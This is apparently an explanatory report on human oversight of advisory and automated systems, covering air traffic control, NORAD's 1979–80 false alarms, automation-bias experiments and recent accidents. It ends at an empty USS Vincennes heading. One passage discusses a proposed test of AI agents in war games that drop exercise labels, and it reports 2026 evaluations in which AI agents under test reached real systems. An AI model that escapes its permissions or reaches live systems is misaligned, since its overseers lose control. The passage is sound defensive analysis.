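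Case-by-case approval is useful only if the person approving can judge the case. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, with help from AI. At that rate of about one target every 86 seconds, ten commanders sharing the approvals without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each target. The checks may still have been good, because staff may have studied many of the targets for months beforehand, but a commander's name on each order wouldn't prove it.

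In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the technology. She calls this danger a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the crew to make sense of a confusing situation.

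Formal control can mean little in practice, even with an advisory-only system, which seems to avoid this problem. Controllers have to explain any delay caused by rejecting good advice and any near miss caused by accepting bad advice. If the display doesn't show why the software chose a climb, and the next aircraft is already calling, the controller can refuse the advice but has little basis for doing so.

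The usual reply is that operators don't carry the responsibility alone. European providers must assess changes to their systems, and the Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements answer part of Elish's objection, but evidence remains a problem because a recording of a controller's voice is easier to find than proof that a design choice made years earlier caused the error.

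Better records would help investigators assign responsibility. In the example of the third aircraft, they would need to know what the controller's screen showed, for how long, and whether anyone had reported the fault before. If the aircraft was clearly visible for two minutes, the controller would have to explain why they gave the clearance. If it never appeared and the provider had ignored five earlier reports, most of the blame belongs with the provider, even though the controller gave the clearance.

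## How systems are built so that advice cannot become an order by itself

The simplest way to stop software from acting is to leave out the connection it would need. If a conflict tool can write to a controller's screen but not to the radio or the data link, even a wrong suggestion can't reach a pilot unless the controller passes it on. There are further checks between the controller and the aircraft. War games need a similar separation, because a headquarters often plays them on the equipment it would use in a real war.

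### From a controller's screen to an aircraft

When a tool's output goes only to a display, the controller has to speak the clearance. The pilot repeats it in a read-back, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the pilot repeats 39,000 feet instead of 37,000, the controller can correct the altitude before the aircraft climbs too far. The pilot also gives the flight's call sign, which shows whether the right crew has answered. But a read-back only tests whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly. If the controller reads out a bad suggestion, the pilot may repeat it perfectly. A busy controller may also miss a mistake because they hear the number they expect.

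With data link, the controller sends the clearance as text, and the pilot either accepts it or replies that the crew can't comply. The crew can't mishear a text clearance, and they can reread it later. The pilot can reject a climb that the aircraft is too heavy to make, but wouldn't know to reject one that leads towards traffic the crew can't see. Pressing an accept button is weaker evidence that the pilot understood the clearance than reading it back aloud, since a pilot can press the button without taking in the message.

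The last barrier is the National Research Council panel's rule that only the pilot may load a control message into the flight management system. If a new route contains a mistyped point 300 miles off course, a pilot who has to load it can look at it on the map first and see the detour. If the route loaded automatically, the aircraft might start turning before anyone noticed the mistake.

Each of these steps can shrink to a single click. If the tool puts its suggestion into a ready-made message, the controller clicks once to send it, and the pilot clicks once to accept it and once to load it. The software's route is then in the flight computer, possibly without anybody having read it. The National Research Council panel described an extreme version in which computers on the ground and in the air exchange control messages with little human involvement. Planners didn't intend to build this,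 but the panel warned that automatic message handling could come close to it, and that pilots would then probably lose track of what the messages contained.

The panel wanted data link used mainly for routine messages, and radio for unusual instructions and for urgent ones in busy airspace. It also suggested that a synthetic voice could read each message aloud in the cockpit as the text appeared. A designer could also make the controller type the altitude before sending it. That would restore some of the checking but lose some of the time that data link saves.

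### Keeping a war game apart from real operations

The strongest safeguard in a war-game simulator is a separate network. If the simulator has no link to the computers that carry real orders, a simulated order can't reach a real unit. Complete separation isn't always possible, because staffs need to practise on their own equipment and live exercises use real ships, aircraft and radios.

Where a simulation network connects to an operational one, a headquarters can label messages as exercise traffic so that recipients know a reported missile strike is simulated. It can also limit what each user or program is permitted to do. A training account, for example, might be able to move simulated brigades but not send anything to a real one. Someone with authority must also make a separate decision before a result from the game becomes an order.

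Labels and account controls are weaker barriers than having no cable between the systems. An officer may copy a line from an exercise report into a briefing without its label, or an account may stay open after the exercise ends. The commander who makes the final decision may then mistake invented events for real ones.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian organisation, watches for missile and bomber attacks. In 1979 its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combined reports from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which track the missile itself. They sent the results to three other command centres: the Pentagon's, its backup in Maryland, and that of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a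 Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that the satellites and some radars also sent data straight to all four centres. Officers could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with what the sensors had detected.

When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four centres held a missile display conference, the lowest level. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 ordinary missile display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, plus 147 about possible threats to North America.

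On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House and Pentagon memos, the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that it was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

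The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that neither the radars, which were working normally, nor the satellites had detected any. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes, although a short history entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

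By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president wasn't on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, reports these details and quotes a protest from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who called the alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger".

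Brown said the warning system had worked as designed. That is a fair description of the sensors, because their data reached the officers by a route the simulated attack hadn't entered. If the test had also put false launches into the satellite data, the officers would have found the false alarm much harder to spot.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software testing NORAD's computers had moved onto the live display and nobody could explain how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He couldn't say whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

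Brown told Carter that a repeat was now impossible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But other equipment could also produce test data. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a radar site still under test treated a simulated target as real on 5 March 1980. The next day, a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as real.

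Staff recognised both errors quickly. For the 6 March test, the organisers had told all users 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights at NORAD and kept a voice line open between the sites, so people still knew a test was under way when the data lost their label.

### False missile counts in 1980

To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent its three partner centres a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The next false warnings came when a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200.

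The figures below come mainly from *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's June report to Carter. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Backup centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None reported | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200 | None reported |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

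The numbers on 28 May vanished after about six seconds, and nobody acted on them. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, two submarine-launched missiles appeared on SAC's screen, followed 18 seconds later by 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, according to Hart and Goldwater. Even so, within about two minutes of the first warning, the SAC duty officer sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.

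Then displays at SAC showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and six minutes later displays at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched ones. The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference. Soon afterwards, a screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets.

By this time every centre thought the data were false. The Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference anyway, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference also started further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false number.

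The error was evident because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in a real attack, and the centres had different totals.

NORAD then restored the 3 June equipment arrangement to see whether the fault would return. It did on 6 June, while the lines to the other centres were still live. A program NORAD had added to catch the error failed to detect it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists a threat assessment conference that day. Brown mentions only a missile display conference, and the two senators do not include 6 June in their list of threat assessment conferences.

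The best-known story about these alarms is in a memoir by Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. Gates wrote that a phone call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified records, connects the story with 3 June 1980, when the alarm did begin in the middle of the night.

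According to the same reconstruction, a chip inserting 2s doesn't explain a display of 9,000 missiles, or of six. The National Security Archive reports that Brown also told Carter that NORAD hadn't been able to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

### How a false number led to a real order

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irreversible action. But GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The records support the senators' conclusion about a nuclear launch, which would have needed many more decisions by senior people.

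But they also show a false number leading almost directly to an order. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews upon any indication of a missile attack, so once a number appeared on the screen, the officer had very little left to decide. Hart and Goldwater defended the alert as prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines doesn't send them to war. That is a good reason to act early, but a person in the chain may add little protection if their checklist requires them to act on whatever the screen shows.

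*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* similarly criticizes the conferences. The officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, but they kept following procedures that had no option for saying they didn't trust the display.

### What NORAD changed

NORAD built a separate $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs to keep simulated attacks away from the live system. Its computers could do the same work as the ones in Cheyenne Mountain, according to GAO, so programmers no longer had to test software on the live system. The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, ten months after the simulated attack.

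NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. The new messages reported only the state of the communications system and had no field for the number of missiles. This was probably the best of the changes, because a stray 2 could no longer look like an attack, even if nobody was paying attention.

Other changes helped people catch errors. NORAD added a program to check that each outgoing message matched the original data, and a display showing what the other centres were receiving. Previously, NORAD's screen had been empty while SAC's showed 2,020 missiles. The National Research Council panel later urged air traffic designers to look for this kind of failure, in which people who must coordinate receive contradictory information.

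SAC also changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. All the centres kept voice lines open so they could quickly identify a false display.

GAO also reported that NORAD's commander now released every outgoing warning. This would have stopped the simulated attack from spreading automatically, but it could delay a real warning. Land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched ones could take less. Brown also told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

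### A proposed test for exercises that use AI

In October 2026, the Eurasia Review commentary *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* proposed a way to test whether exercise data can still escape now that armed forces use AI in their war games. It imagines one AI assistant summarising an invented missile strike, a second turning the summary into a briefing, and a third finding the briefing and recommending an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way, and an officer receives three documents that agree but all come from one invented event. Their agreement would make the error more convincing, whereas the different totals on the screens in June 1980 helped expose the error.

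The commentator wants NATO and its partners to test the passage from exercise to operations before they accept a system. Each event would keep a record of its origin through every summary and export. AI agents used in training would have narrow permissions that expire. The systems that receive the agents' requests would enforce those permissions, because writing "exercise only" in an agent's instructions wouldn't stop it from using a live connection. Moving anything into real operations would need a separate decision.

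Exercise directors would then try to break these protections by removing a label, replaying an old briefing, inserting contradictory reports and sending a simulated order towards a protected live service. They would record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether later tasks kept running after the first agent stopped, and how long it took to regain control.

This is one person's proposal, and NATO's AI strategy doesn't require such a test, though it does call for systems that people can trace and govern. The commentator says that announcements of two recent exercises, one by the US Army and one by NATO, reported no breach caused by AI. The danger is still realistic, since misconfigured evaluations in 2026 let AI agents under test reach real systems. Soviet reactions to NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 suggest that better labels inside an exercise wouldn't reassure an enemy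 watching from outside.

The commentator expects the objection that more controls would make exercises slow and artificial, and replies that directors can keep the scenario as difficult as they like if they limit what its results can authorise. Deciding where to run the test is harder. Removing labels on a live network could cause the accident the test is meant to detect, as NORAD's attempt to reproduce its fault did on 6 June 1980. A separate copy is safer, but it may lack the forgotten account or connection through which a false report would escape. Directors could test on a copy first, then on the live network with the precautions that worked on 6 March 1980, telling every user in advance and keeping a voice line open throughout.

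## How well people judge the advice they are given

Not letting software operate the radio or the weapons makes people safer only if the controller or officer it advises catches its bad advice. The software is useful only if that person also accepts its good advice. In experiments with controllers, cadets and members of the public, people have accepted bad advice and rejected good advice.

### Why most alerts can be false

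A conflict alert can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose software checks a million pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are in real conflict. It catches 99 percent of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other pairs. That produces 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 percent of the alerts are real:

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

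Safe pairs outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to one, so even a tiny error rate on safe pairs produces far more alerts than the real conflicts do. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows the effects of different improvements to the software.

| Real conflicts caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
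| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Although catching every conflict makes little difference, flagging fewer safe pairs helps a lot. The easy way to do this is to wait for stronger signs of danger, but the software may then miss some real conflicts. In the last row, ten conflicting pairs get no alert.

Real systems can do even worse than the first row. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts that a control system for upper airspace in West Africa issued over 11 months. Experts who reviewed the alerts judged 313 of them to be false.

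### Do controllers ignore alerts?

A controller who knows that ten out of eleven alerts are false might stop hurrying to check them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five American facilities. They classified each alert as true or false and checked whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft lost separation.

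In one study of air traffic controllers, 47 percent of the alerts were false. But at facilities with more false alerts, controllers weren't slower to respond to true ones or more likely to leave them unanswered, and aircraft didn't lose separation more often. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert went off.

This is good news, though comparing five facilities is a fairly weak test. If false alerts had made controllers everywhere a little less attentive, the comparison might not show it. Alerts matter most when a controller has missed a conflict completely, and such cases are too rare to affect the averages much.

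The FAA commissioned a study after several incidents in which controllers didn't seem to respond properly to alerts. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said on the radio. Controllers gave no response to 62 percent of the alerts at en route centres and 44 percent at the facilities that handle traffic around airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close.

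When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. Many alerts were also very brief, which suggests that the controller had already solved the problem or it had gone away by itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information.

A year later, the same three researchers gave much lower figures in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), estimating that 62 percent of en route conflict alerts were unnecessary. The two estimates seem to count different things. The 62 percent figure matches the share of alerts that got no response. Controllers had already acted before about another 25 percent of alerts (67 percent of the remaining 38 percent), which brings the total to about 87 percent.

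Controllers mostly found conflicts for themselves and were often already solving the problem when the alert came, so an alert with no response wasn't necessarily ignored. Allendoerfer and colleagues still wanted the FAA to make reducing these alerts a top priority, because each one interrupts a controller's work and may make the next one less convincing.

### When the software misses something

People who rely too much on software can make two kinds of error. They may overlook a danger because the software didn't report it, which researchers call an error of omission, or do the wrong thing because the software recommended it, which is an error of commission. Automation bias is the tendency to make either error. Complacency, a closely related term, means checking the software less than its reliability justifies.

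Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of free flight. Under this proposed system, pilots would choose their own routes and share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

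Complacency is a likely explanation, since people who expect software to find conflicts may search the screen less carefully. The result shows that a controller can be less safe with an aid than without one, but it concerns a single conflict, so it doesn't show that an imperfect aid does more harm than good overall.

More reliable software could make this problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. People learn to check software that fails every day, but they may get out of the habit if it fails only once a year.

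*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that automated tasks to different degrees. With more automation, people generally did better at routine work, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to helping choose an action.

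The 1998 rule lets software suggest a preferred action even for risky tasks, which fits poorly with the finding by Onnasch and colleagues. A tool that displays "climb to 37,000 feet" can't move an aircraft, but it already crosses the boundary they identified between analysing information and choosing an action. When a tool only shows which two aircraft are in conflict, the controller still has to think of a solution and is probably better prepared if the tool stops working.

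### Testing automation bias with aircraft pictures

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by features such as tail shape and had five practice rounds. They then judged ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

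After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also decided at random whether its advice was right or wrong.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

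Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice could be right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and taking advice is sensible when you can hardly do a task. The experiment is better evidence of how readily people defer to AI than of whether they can tell good advice from bad.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of the same age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

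| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets were much better at the task, which might have explained why they took less bad advice, but the gap remained after this adjustment.

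Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and AI education explain the difference. This is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of training from the kind of person who goes to West Point. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. The cadets were also students looking at pictures, so their results may not apply to officers in a headquarters under attack.

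The results for good advice are harder to interpret. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but the count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so otherwise the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct answers. The paper describes leaving out the rounds in which they already agreed, but it counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they got any AI advice. The authors acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

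### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers have been rejecting good software for decades. In *Potential Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Air Traffic Control*, Elias (1985) complained that advanced tools seldom reached control rooms. At his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people had little trouble with algorithms they couldn't see, such as those that tracked aircraft on radar. But when a well-designed algorithm helped to find or solve conflicts, it often clashed with the way controllers worked, and some test subjects thought it got in their way.

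Controllers may reject software because it solves problems differently from them, or because they just don't like taking advice from a machine. To separate these explanations, researchers in a European project called MUFASA showed controllers their own earlier solutions but said the software had produced them (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*).

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. In the first week, they handled short traffic scenes without advice. Each scene had one planned conflict hidden among other aircraft. The researchers showed four basic scenes four times each, rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left so that the scenes looked different but the conflict stayed the same. The other aircraft also needed attention, which made the repetition harder to notice.

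The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into suggestions. In the last week, the controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. When a conflict arose, the screen showed a new heading or speed for one aircraft, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the suggestions were the controller's own solutions to the same conflicts. The other half were a colleague's safe but different solutions, such as slowing one aircraft instead of turning the other. Interviews afterwards confirmed that the controllers hadn't recognised their own work.

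| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75% | 57% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers were clearly more likely to accept advice that matched their own way of thinking, but they still rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. A dislike of machines could be one reason, so Westin ran a follow-up with five controllers in which the advice supposedly came from either a person or software. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but in the simulation they didn't treat the two differently. Five people are too few to establish whether a dislike of machines played a part.

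The controllers' own inconsistency is a better explanation. Westin compared their solutions to repeated conflicts and found that each controller was consistent about the general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but much less consistent about details such as turning left or right. A controller who turned an aircraft right in week one might have preferred a left turn in week four, no matter who gave the advice.

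The instructions may also have encouraged rejections. The researchers told controllers that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and invited them to find solutions they preferred. Rejecting one safe solution for another isn't really an error, so the 25 percent figure reflects taste more than poor judgement.

Controllers accepted 75 percent of suggestions in busy scenes and 57 percent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. Some said afterwards that they began to follow the display and cut short their own assessment when they were busy. This did no harm because every suggestion worked, but with less reliable software they might have accepted bad advice when they had the least time to recover from it.

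The researchers also compared approval with veto and found no difference, probably because the two designs differ only when nobody answers, and controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds.

### When a person makes the software worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. Ideally, the person would correct the program's mistakes, and together they would do better than either alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Teams did better when people were stronger than the AI than when the AI was stronger.

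A person who reviews every answer from a piece of software can make the results worse. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases. If the reviewer corrects half of the ten mistakes but wrongly rejects a tenth of the 90 right answers, the review adds five right answers and loses nine. That leaves 86, four fewer than the software would have got alone.

If the software is right 90 percent of the time, a person can improve on it only by rejecting its bad advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject its good advice. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio rises to 99. A person who rejected 2 percent of the good advice would then do worse than the software, even if they corrected every mistake it made.

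Controllers still have reason to check the software's suggestions, because accepting a bad one can do far more harm than rejecting a good one, and the arithmetic counts both mistakes equally. But the arithmetic does suggest that reviewing everything is a poor use of a person's time when the software is much better at the task. People can probably add more by concentrating on information the software can't access.

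### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to tell people how far to trust the software. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Comparable members of the public responded almost identically to the two descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the adviser labelled well-tested was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random. The cadets had no way of knowing that the label they trusted was worthless. Such a label would usually be useful in real life, but the result shows that a misleading one can do damage.

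Accurate reliability labels are hard to produce. The National Research Council panel warned against putting too much faith in a figure such as 99.7 percent reliability, partly because no analyst can foresee every kind of failure. Its example was a construction worker whose digger cut off the power to New York's approach control facility.

A warning about a specific prediction, like the amber markings in URET, may be more useful than a general label because it shows the controller which advice to check. The aircraft test didn't include such warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues similarly suggested making conflict alerts more noticeable as the danger grows, but they didn't test the idea.

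Another common proposal is to show people more of the reasoning behind advice. Westin tried this with nine trainee controllers, who used two versions of a display that marked safe and unsafe headings. One version also showed more about how the two conflicting aircraft related to each other. The trainees understood that version better and used speed changes more often to solve conflicts, which suggests that the display also influenced their choices. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the answer for themselves.

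Matching software to a controller's own methods raised acceptance by 18 percentage points in the MUFASA experiment. This could help introduce a good tool that controllers would otherwise refuse. But Westin warns that controllers can come to trust personalised software regardless of how well it works. If a tool learns that a controller usually turns aircraft to the right, it may suggest a right turn when that is a mistake, and the controller may be the person least likely to notice.

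Letting people practise with software that sometimes fails seems more promising, because it trains them to check. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though they still didn't check everything. The experiment was too small and too unlike a control room to show how long the habit would last among controllers who see the software give correct advice every day.

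## Accidents and near misses in which the system only advised

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure on a controller whose aircraft are seconds from colliding. Accident investigators can often establish what the controller saw and did, and how much time there was to respond. It is harder to tell whether the software would have done better if it could have acted.

### Guam, 1997

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, approached the American island of Guam in the dark. The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that shows pilots whether they are too high or too low, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent from their distance and altitude. They came down too early and hit high ground about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

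Guam's controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which compares an aircraft's altitude with the height of the ground and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The controller then warns the crew by radio. But the FAA had deliberately restricted the system on Guam, so the controllers got no warning to pass on. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's account of the accident, attributes the restriction to doubts about the system's reliability.

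In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, mainly blamed the captain for preparing and flying the approach badly, and the other two crew members for not checking him. The captain was tired, and had said about 20 minutes before the crash that he was sleepy. The NTSB listed the restricted warning, and the FAA's poor management of it, as contributing causes.

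Simulations after the crash indicated that the unrestricted system would have alerted controllers about a minute before impact, which was probably enough time for a radio call and a climb. A system that sent the climb command automatically might have saved a few more seconds, but it would have depended on the same software. The FAA would have been unlikely to let that software make airliners climb if it didn't trust it enough to let it sound an alarm.

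### Washington, 29 January 2025

A US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The helicopter was following a set route down the Potomac River, and the jet was curving across that route to land. Nearly two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for watching another aircraft and staying clear of it. The controller agreed.

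The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airliners approaching in the dark, and radio interference had removed the word "circling" from the controller's description of the jet's path.

The tower's conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to an NTSB (2026) presentation.

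| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert sounds and flashes in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter's crew if they have the jet in sight |
| 17 | He tells them to pass behind it, but one of the pilots presses the transmit switch and blocks most of the message |
| 15 | The instructor says he has an aircraft in sight and asks again for visual separation, and the controller agrees |
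| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter and pull up |

The alert correctly identified the two aircraft. The controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Under FAA rules, he should then have issued a safety alert, telling each crew where the other aircraft was and, if feasible, how to avoid it. He did not tell the helicopter's crew where to look, and he never warned the jet's crew. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

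The controller was covering two positions, one for helicopters and one for airliners. According to The Washington Times (2026), he was handling 12 aircraft in the last 90 seconds, five of them helicopters, and had told his supervisor he felt overwhelmed. The NTSB report says he had thought about asking to split the positions, but didn't because a helicopter left the area.

The alert was also familiar to controllers. It could be heard during 18 controller transmissions in the half-hour before the accident, although radar recordings of the last 18 minutes show only five separate activations. Controllers said they often got alerts for aircraft that were already moving apart. The alert looked and sounded the same whether the software had projected a collision or only found two aircraft close together. The NTSB asked the FAA to make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, a change that researchers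 working for the FAA had suggested almost two decades earlier.

But the NTSB's finding of probable cause starts with problems that existed well before the alert. The FAA had put a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path, hadn't reviewed it properly, and relied too much on pilots seeing each other. The helicopter was also above the route's 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low. The controllers' overload and the missing safety alerts were further causes.

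### Could a stronger system have prevented the Washington collision?

The jet carried a collision avoidance system that can order pilots to climb or descend. About 20 seconds before the collision it announced "Traffic, traffic", but it didn't tell the crew where to look. It gave no command because its designers had blocked commands below 900 feet during a descent, to limit unnecessary ones. The NTSB simulated several alternatives:

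| Equipment | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Newer collision avoidance system on the jet, with the existing altitude limits | Traffic warning about 8 seconds earlier, but no command |
| The same system, allowed to give commands down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 90% |
| A helicopter version, still in development, on the helicopter | Risk falls by more than 50% |
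| Alerts on the jet based on broadcast aircraft positions | Spoken warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance |

This is fairly good evidence that a system with more authority could have saved the two aircraft. The pilots would have had to obey it, though their airline had trained them to. The NTSB also wants the FAA to check whether commands so close to the ground are safe. The last row covers only advice, which would have given the jet's crew almost a minute to look for the helicopter.

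Letting the tower's conflict alert software issue instructions itself is less attractive. It could have sent one over a data channel, which a pilot's transmit switch couldn't block, nine seconds before the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. But it would also have acted on other alerts, and could have turned airliners away from the runway to avoid aircraft that posed no threat.

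### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

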